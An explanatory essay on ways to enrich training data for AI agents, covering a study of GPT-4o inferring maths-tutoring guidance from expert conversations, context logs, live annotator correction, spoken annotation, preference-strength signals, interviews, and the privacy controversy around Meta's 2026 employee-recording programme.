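A model can study many examples of experts at work and infer a general method, rather than writing a thought for each action. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance produced this way with guidance from interviews.

Their material came from a 2024 study of online maths tutoring by Rose Wang, Dorottya Demszky and others. It contains 700 short conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, each ending with the child making a mistake. In one, the tutor says that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the child answers that he has 10 left. The original tutor, a novice, praised the attempt and awarded a point. An expert who later read the conversation suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

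The 2024 team had also interviewed four expert maths tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed their answers into three steps, which served as the experts' own account of what they do. The tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind it. Each step has a menu of options, such as "careless" for the error or "Provide a hint" for the strategy.

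Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write three versions of expert maths teachers' thinking process. It wrote the first without any conversations, using only what it had already learned. For the second, it received 320 conversations, each with the novice's and the expert's reply, and could write any number of steps. For the third, it received the same conversations but had to write exactly three steps, as in the guidance from the interviews.

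In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to children's mistakes in 122 new conversations. The model then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding it was, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

The second experiment tested whether the guidance helped people. The researchers recruited 500 adults online who had never tutored maths, and kept 456 after excluding those who didn't follow the instructions or failed an attention check. Every participant saw three example conversations with experts' replies, and all but one group also received guidance. Participants then each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted each reply's score from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

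| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Number of novices | Novices' shortfall from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from expert interviews | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

In both experiments, replies scored higher when they were written with guidance that GPT-4o inferred from conversations, with no limit on steps, than with the experts' steps. The difference was 0.25 points for GPT-4o's replies and 0.52 points for the novices'. Novices who used the inferred guidance scored about as well as the experts. They were 0.09 points lower, which isn't reliably different from zero.

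When GPT-4o had to use three steps, its guidance was not reliably better than the experts' in either experiment. The format of the guidance may therefore matter as much as its source. GPT-4o's unrestricted guidance gave novices eight instructions in order, while with the experts' steps they had to choose from long menus.

### Hidden knowledge or plainer instructions?

Cho and colleagues see their results as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. On this view, the experts' replies contained knowledge that their interviews had missed, and GPT-4o put it into words. The effect of adding more conversations fits this view well. When GPT-4o inferred its guidance from only one to three conversations, the resulting replies were inconsistent and scored near or below the experts'. With many more conversations, the replies became consistently better, so GPT-4o seems to have learned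 something from the examples.

But much of what the inferred guidance added was not hard to put into words. With the novices, it beat the experts' steps by 0.82 points on caring but by only about 0.2 points on usefulness, which could be chance. The inferred guidance was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' steps included encouragement only as one of several options. About 60% of the replies written with the inferred guidance opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% with the guidance GPT-4o produced without conversations.

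Expert tutors could surely say "praise the effort" if someone asked how they begin a reply. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which people could put into words but happen not to. The interviews had produced a framework for classifying tutors' decisions, and such a framework can classify them well without being good instructions for a beginner.

General teaching advice also worked surprisingly well. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o tips from two college teaching websites, neither specific to maths. Its replies had overall scores that were not reliably different from those it got using guidance inferred from 320 conversations. The inferred guidance made replies more useful than the two sets of tips did, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but less caring than the first set did. Guidance inferred from all 420 training conversations beat both sets of tips overall. GPT-4o therefore seems to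 have learned something specific about correcting maths mistakes from the conversations, though this accounts for only part of the total benefit.

The result also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance inferred from conversations still worked better than the experts' steps. But it was not reliably better than guidance the same models wrote without conversations, so these models may already have learned enough about teaching to give good advice. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' steps worked best.

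The scoring is another limit, because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and judged the replies. Cho and colleagues also scored the replies with another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, and found a similar pattern. Eight experienced tutors then rated a sample of 40 replies, with six tutors rating each one. Their ranking correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), so the scores are less certain on the quality that matters most for learning. No child received any of the replies, and the study tested novices only straight after a brief introduction, so it can't show whether the children would have learned more or whether the novices would have kept their new habits.

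The study is a good reason for data collectors to keep experts' behaviour as well as their explanations, and to keep novices' attempts at the same cases for comparison. Asking experts is still useful, because they could correct guidance that a model drafts from the recorded replies, much as the surgeons corrected write-ups of their interviews. They could also add what the record lacks. For example, a tutor might know that a child had missed the lessons on subtraction, which no model could infer from a four-line conversation about cookies.

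## Which other additions to the record help?

A context log is an automatic record of the circumstances of an action, such as open files, earlier messages or instructions received. A school's attendance register, attached to the tutoring conversation, would be a simple one. It might show that the child had missed the lessons on subtraction, even if nobody asked the tutor. Other additions require people to do more, such as correcting a model while it works, speaking instead of typing, explaining their preferences or being interviewed.

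### Logging the surroundings

Software would log the accountant's morning by recording, at each click, which documents were open, which messages had recently arrived and what was on the clipboard. The designers would add some of this to the observation *o*, alongside the screenshot. The log would capture a delivery note that arrived as a PDF, but not one written in pencil or a phone call.

In *PointAloud*, Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) built a richer log for architectural software. When a designer speaks, the program transcribes the words, and a language model summarises and sorts them. The program then pins a note to the relevant part of the floor plan, along with the pointer's path and the nearby design elements. The pointer's path matters because a designer might say "this is too narrow", and the transcript alone wouldn't show which door they meant.

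Twelve professionals tried the system and a simpler version with only a live transcript. They felt the full system did more to help them use their spoken thoughts and keep track of their work. The researchers didn't train a model on the notes, so this is evidence only about people's experience of the tool.

Evidence about models is less direct, since *Qwen-CUA*'s main results don't isolate the effect of its personalised recordings. Adding history helped in one related experiment and hurt in another. Pitis and colleagues' reward model predicted simulated users' choices much better when it had a profile inferred from their earlier choices, which revealed their tastes. The driving clone in Grand Theft Auto V did worse when it received the car's recent path, which mostly showed what the driver had just done.

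Office logs can contain misleading cues of their own, because people choose when to open documents. Suppose the accountant opens a delivery note only when a draft invoice looks wrong, and 90% of the opened notes lead to a correction. An open note then strongly predicts a correction, whatever the note contains. If the firm tells its agent to open the note for every invoice, an agent relying on this cue will change about nine drafts in ten, even if only one in ten is wrong. Held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because a correction usually follows an open note in those too.

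Imprecise timestamps cause a similar problem. If the log rounds times to the nearest hour, an email saying "thanks for fixing the desks" may appear to arrive before the correction. A model could then learn to treat the email as a reason for the correction when it was a result, like the dashboard light that came on whenever the driver braked.

Developers can test for such cues by swapping in the delivery note from a different order. An agent that reads the note should change its answer, while one that only responds to an open PDF won't. Logging takes little of the worker's time, so its main drawbacks are the storage it needs, the need for checks like this one, and the privacy concerns it raises.

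### Correcting the model as it works

ByteDance built a platform that lets annotators correct its agent during a task instead of afterwards. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, it works as follows:

1. The annotator receives a task in a virtual machine or browser that runs in the cloud.
2. At each step, the latest version of the agent proposes actions and gives its reasoning.
3. The annotator accepts a proposal or replaces it with a better thought and action.
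4. The computer carries out the chosen action, and the annotator sees the result on live video before the next decision.
5. The platform saves the whole trajectory for training.

ByteDance's team regularly updates both the agent and the tasks, so annotators spend their time on the current agent's weaknesses. In an older method, annotators corrected recordings of finished attempts, which ByteDance considers inefficient because nobody could step in before the agent failed.

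The resulting data is only partly on-policy, though the technical report describes it as strictly so. If the agent proposes billing for 8 desks and the annotator types 7 instead, the file contains the right choice at that moment, but not an invoice that already says 8, because the annotator stepped in before the computer acted. An agent working alone will sometimes produce that invoice, and these corrections won't have taught it how to recover. Annotators could get this benefit of DAgger by letting some harmless mistakes through before correcting them.

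An accepted proposal is also ambiguous. The annotator may think it is the best action, or may accept an adequate one because replacing it takes longer. The platform improves the choice of situations but loses some personal context, because its virtual machine doesn't contain the annotator's own files and history. ByteDance's think-aloud recorder, by contrast, ran on people's own computers.

UI-TARS-2's main results can't show how much live correction contributed, and the same is true of the spoken reasoning. The best controlled comparison with fixed demonstrations is still Swamy and colleagues' slot-machine game, in which on-policy training did better. That experiment used small models and artificial experts, so it isn't evidence about current computer agents.

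A fair test on computer agents would give two groups of annotators equal paid hours, with one group recording new demonstrations and the other correcting the agent. Comparing equal numbers of trajectories would leave out the time correctors spend reading and judging the agent's proposals at every step.

*Qwen-CUA* uses a cheaper way to aim human effort at an agent's weaknesses. After each training run, *Qwen-CUA* looks for tasks the new model can't solve and kinds of software it handles badly, then collects new human recordings of those tasks and software. This directs people to the right tasks, but not to the screens the agent reaches by making mistakes.

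### Speaking instead of typing

Image description provides the clearest evidence that speech lets people record more. In *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), annotators described images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds instead of typing. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model turned the transcripts into captions. Unlike typed answers, the audio also gave the researchers some evidence that a person had produced each description. ByteDance cites this work as the inspiration for its think-aloud recordings.

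In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much faster speaking is than typing, in experiments with eight people. They counted the pairs of objects and attributes in each description, such as a tennis court and its blue colour. People produced about 24 pairs a minute when speaking and 10 when typing, a ratio of about 2.4. Earlier research cited in the paper found a ratio of about 3 for words, at 161 a minute spoken and 53 typed, so people may use somewhat more words per pair when they speak.

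The researchers also tried to reduce repetition, because people who describe the same image separately mostly mention the same things. In the new method, one person describes the whole image, and each later person reads the text so far and says only what is missing. In the paper's example, a satellite photo of tennis courts, the merged description eventually covers the streetlights and the colours of the parked cars.

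| | Separate descriptions | Descriptions in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Object–attribute pairs per image | 33.6 | 36.7 |
| Pairs per second | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Average retrieval accuracy of a model trained on them | 40.5% | 41.1% |

These speeds imply about 87 seconds of work per image instead of 112, a smaller saving than the 48% the paper reports. The last row comes from CLIP, a fairly small model that matches images with text. Its slight gain of 0.6 percentage points comes from having people take turns, so it doesn't show whether a model learns more from spoken descriptions than from typed ones.

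Recording speech can work at a larger scale and in many languages. In *DenseAnnotate* (2025), more than 1,000 annotators described images and 3D scenes aloud in 20 languages, marking each part as they spoke about it. The dataset covers 3,531 images, 898 scenes and 7,460 objects. As with the pointer in *PointAloud*, a model can use the marks to find what words such as "the small one" refer to.

A description of a photo in the dataset helps a model interpret something it already receives. An accountant's commentary may mention a phone call, but the model still won't receive calls when it works. Recording the commentary as speech would make it quicker to collect, but the image studies give little reason to expect it to help the model in the way photo descriptions do.

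### Strength, reasons and response time

Annotators can say how strongly they prefer an answer with one extra click. Developers can then require a larger gap between the scores of outputs that differ a lot, by training the reward model with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − m),

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose A leads by one point. With m = 0, the formula gives 0.73. If the annotator called A "much better" and the developer sets m = 2 for such cases, it gives 0.27, and training pushes the scores further apart. A lead of three points is now necessary to reach 0.73.

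The labels don't fully solve the problem of weighing one person's preference against another's. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the 80% of users who find the information a nuisance choose "slightly better" for the answer without it, and the 20% who badly need it choose "much better" for the answer with it. If a developer counts "much" as three times "slightly", the total is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and the chatbot still leaves the grant out. The weight would have to exceed four to change the result, and the labels don't determine what it should be. The greater consistency of "much better" verdicts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that the labels contain real information, but it doesn't show how much a reward model would gain from them.

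Response time is another clue to strength, and software can record it without asking the annotator anything. In a common psychological model of choice, known as drift-diffusion, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for A or for B. A stronger preference moves the total faster. With suitable units, if v is the strength of the preference for A, then

P(A) = σ(2v) and average time = tanh(v)/v.

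As v approaches zero, P(A) approaches 0.5 and the average time approaches 1. With v = 2, the person picks A 98% of the time, and the average time is 0.48. A group of indifferent people and a group in which half strongly prefer A (v = 2) and half strongly prefer B (v = −2) both split evenly between A and B, so their votes look the same. But if the indifferent group takes 10 seconds on average, the divided group takes about 4.8 seconds.

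*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes using response times for this kind of problem. This is harder with chatbot answers because annotators spend much of their time reading. Long answers, interruptions and payment by the task all change how long annotators take without changing their preferences. A developer would at least have to adjust for each annotator's reading speed and the length of the answers, which the formula above doesn't do.

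Written rationales can distinguish between people who vote against the same answer, such as one with many citations, for different reasons. But a rationale can also reveal the verdict it explains. This may have happened in Pitis and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the contexts after seeing the choice. A fair test would be to train one reward model with rationales and one without, then evaluate both on new comparisons that have no rationales.

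Writing a rationale also takes longer than clicking on a choice, and having to explain can change what people decide. Annotators should therefore choose before they explain. Collecting reasons for only a random sample of choices would cost less and might be enough to show which criteria people use.

### Interviews as training data and grading criteria

An interviewer could ask the accountant what looked wrong with the draft, what else they considered and when they would have sent a credit note instead. Developers could turn the answers into written examples for training, or into criteria for grading an agent's work, such as:

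- the quantity matches the delivery record
- before issuing a credit note, the agent checks how this customer handles mismatched invoices
- the invoice leaves in time for payment by the end of the month

Unlike a log, criteria like these can apply to invoices that nobody has recorded. A person or another model could use them to score the agent, and the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

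There appears to be no direct test of whether structured interviews help, such as training the same model with and without interview material, or comparing grading criteria from interviews with criteria that experts simply wrote down. The closest experiment is by Cho and colleagues, who added the tutors' steps to GPT-4o's instructions but didn't train it on them. The steps helped little more than advice the model wrote from its own knowledge. Interviews should help more when the knowledge isn't public, as with the nurses' cues for sepsis, but this is a prediction from studies of people.

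Interviews also take an analyst 30 hours or more to capture one hour of expertise. An OpenCUA annotator could record about 300 short demonstrations in that time. Interviews are the better choice only if they uncover something that applies to many tasks or that recordings would never reveal.

Developers would also have to grade the agent on more than the criteria it was trained to meet. Not doing so was a weakness of Campbell and colleagues' test of their surgical course. For the accountant's agent, a more independent measure would be whether customers pay without a dispute.

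### Meta records its own staff

Collecting these additions often affects people other than the person at the keyboard, which makes the additions harder to use. Meta's 2026 attempt to record its employees shows why other people are affected.

In April, Meta told employees in the United States that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and to take occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes the internal memos, which Reuters had seen. The company said its models struggled with ordinary actions such as choosing from dropdown menus, and that staff could help by doing their daily work. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted agents to do most of the work and to learn from the moments when people felt a need to intervene. Correcting agents live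 would then be part of everyone's job. Meta promised not to use the recordings to assess performance.

Mark Zuckerberg gave a further reason at a staff meeting on 30 April, according to leaked audio quoted by Common Dreams. He argued that models learn from watching very capable people, and that Meta's thousands of strong engineers could teach its models to code faster than competitors could teach theirs.

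Recording employees at their own desks has some merit, because their work involves the real files, colleagues and deadlines that assigned tasks lack.

Employees objected almost at once, asking how Meta would avoid capturing health and financial information when the tool could observe Gmail, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Bosworth replied that people with concerns might want to avoid checking personal email on a work computer, and that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, and some staff feared that the recordings would help replace more of them.

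The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* objected to reusing people's work as training data without their consent. It also complained that some executives could opt out and that leadership hadn't produced a completed privacy review, although Bosworth had told staff that the project had passed one.

The recording went further than the first announcement suggested. In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that it covered more than 200 apps and websites, and that some employees' home internet use had risen sharply. An employee who analysed the tool's log files with Claude concluded that it also collected code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. She argued that such data could teach an AI which menu option to choose and what to do next, as well as how to click. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate".

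Her description is close to what a designer of context logs would want, but the details that explain an action are often private.

In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Later that month, an engineer found that databases of the recordings were open to anyone inside the company. Rollet and Dixit (2026) reported in *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* that the exposed material included private conversations and performance data. Meta suspended the programme and said it had no sign that employees had accessed the data improperly, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

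Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended in September, by which time more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the case provides evidence about the drawbacks of recording more but none about the benefits.

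### Privacy, consent and changed behaviour

One person's consent can't cover everyone in a context log. Meta installed its tool only in the United States, but Paul and Sterling found that it would also capture messages from colleagues abroad. A lawyer at the privacy group NOYB told them that feeding such messages into an AI model was incompatible with the purpose people had written them for, which matters under European law. The accountant's log would have the same problem, since it might include the manager's messages and the customer's name.

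Removing names helps protect people's privacy, but it can also prevent them from withdrawing their data later. Meta said it would separate the recordings from employees' identities, and that it therefore couldn't find or delete one person's data. Labeling each person's recordings with a random code, and giving only that person a copy of the code, would allow deletion. But messages and documents can identify someone even without a name.

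Pauses and exemptions leave out some kinds of work more than others. If people stop the recorder whenever they handle salaries, illness or complaints, a model gets few examples of work that calls for discretion. They may also move a sensitive conversation to a phone, and the log will look complete even though the conversation is missing. Nobody has published a measurement of how Meta's staff changed their behaviour, but Bosworth's advice about personal email was a request to change it. A log that marks when someone paused, without recording why, would at least show where information is missing.

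OpenCUA let its annotators review their recordings before uploading them. Review lets people remove private details, but they may also withhold their failures and embarrassing mistakes. Reviewing and thinking aloud both take time, and workers who aren't paid for that time will rush the task or the commentary.

Many of these drawbacks grow with the amount recorded, so it makes sense to run a small pilot before logging everything. If a pilot with willing accountants showed that agents needed the delivery note, the firm could record that document without recording everyone's messages.
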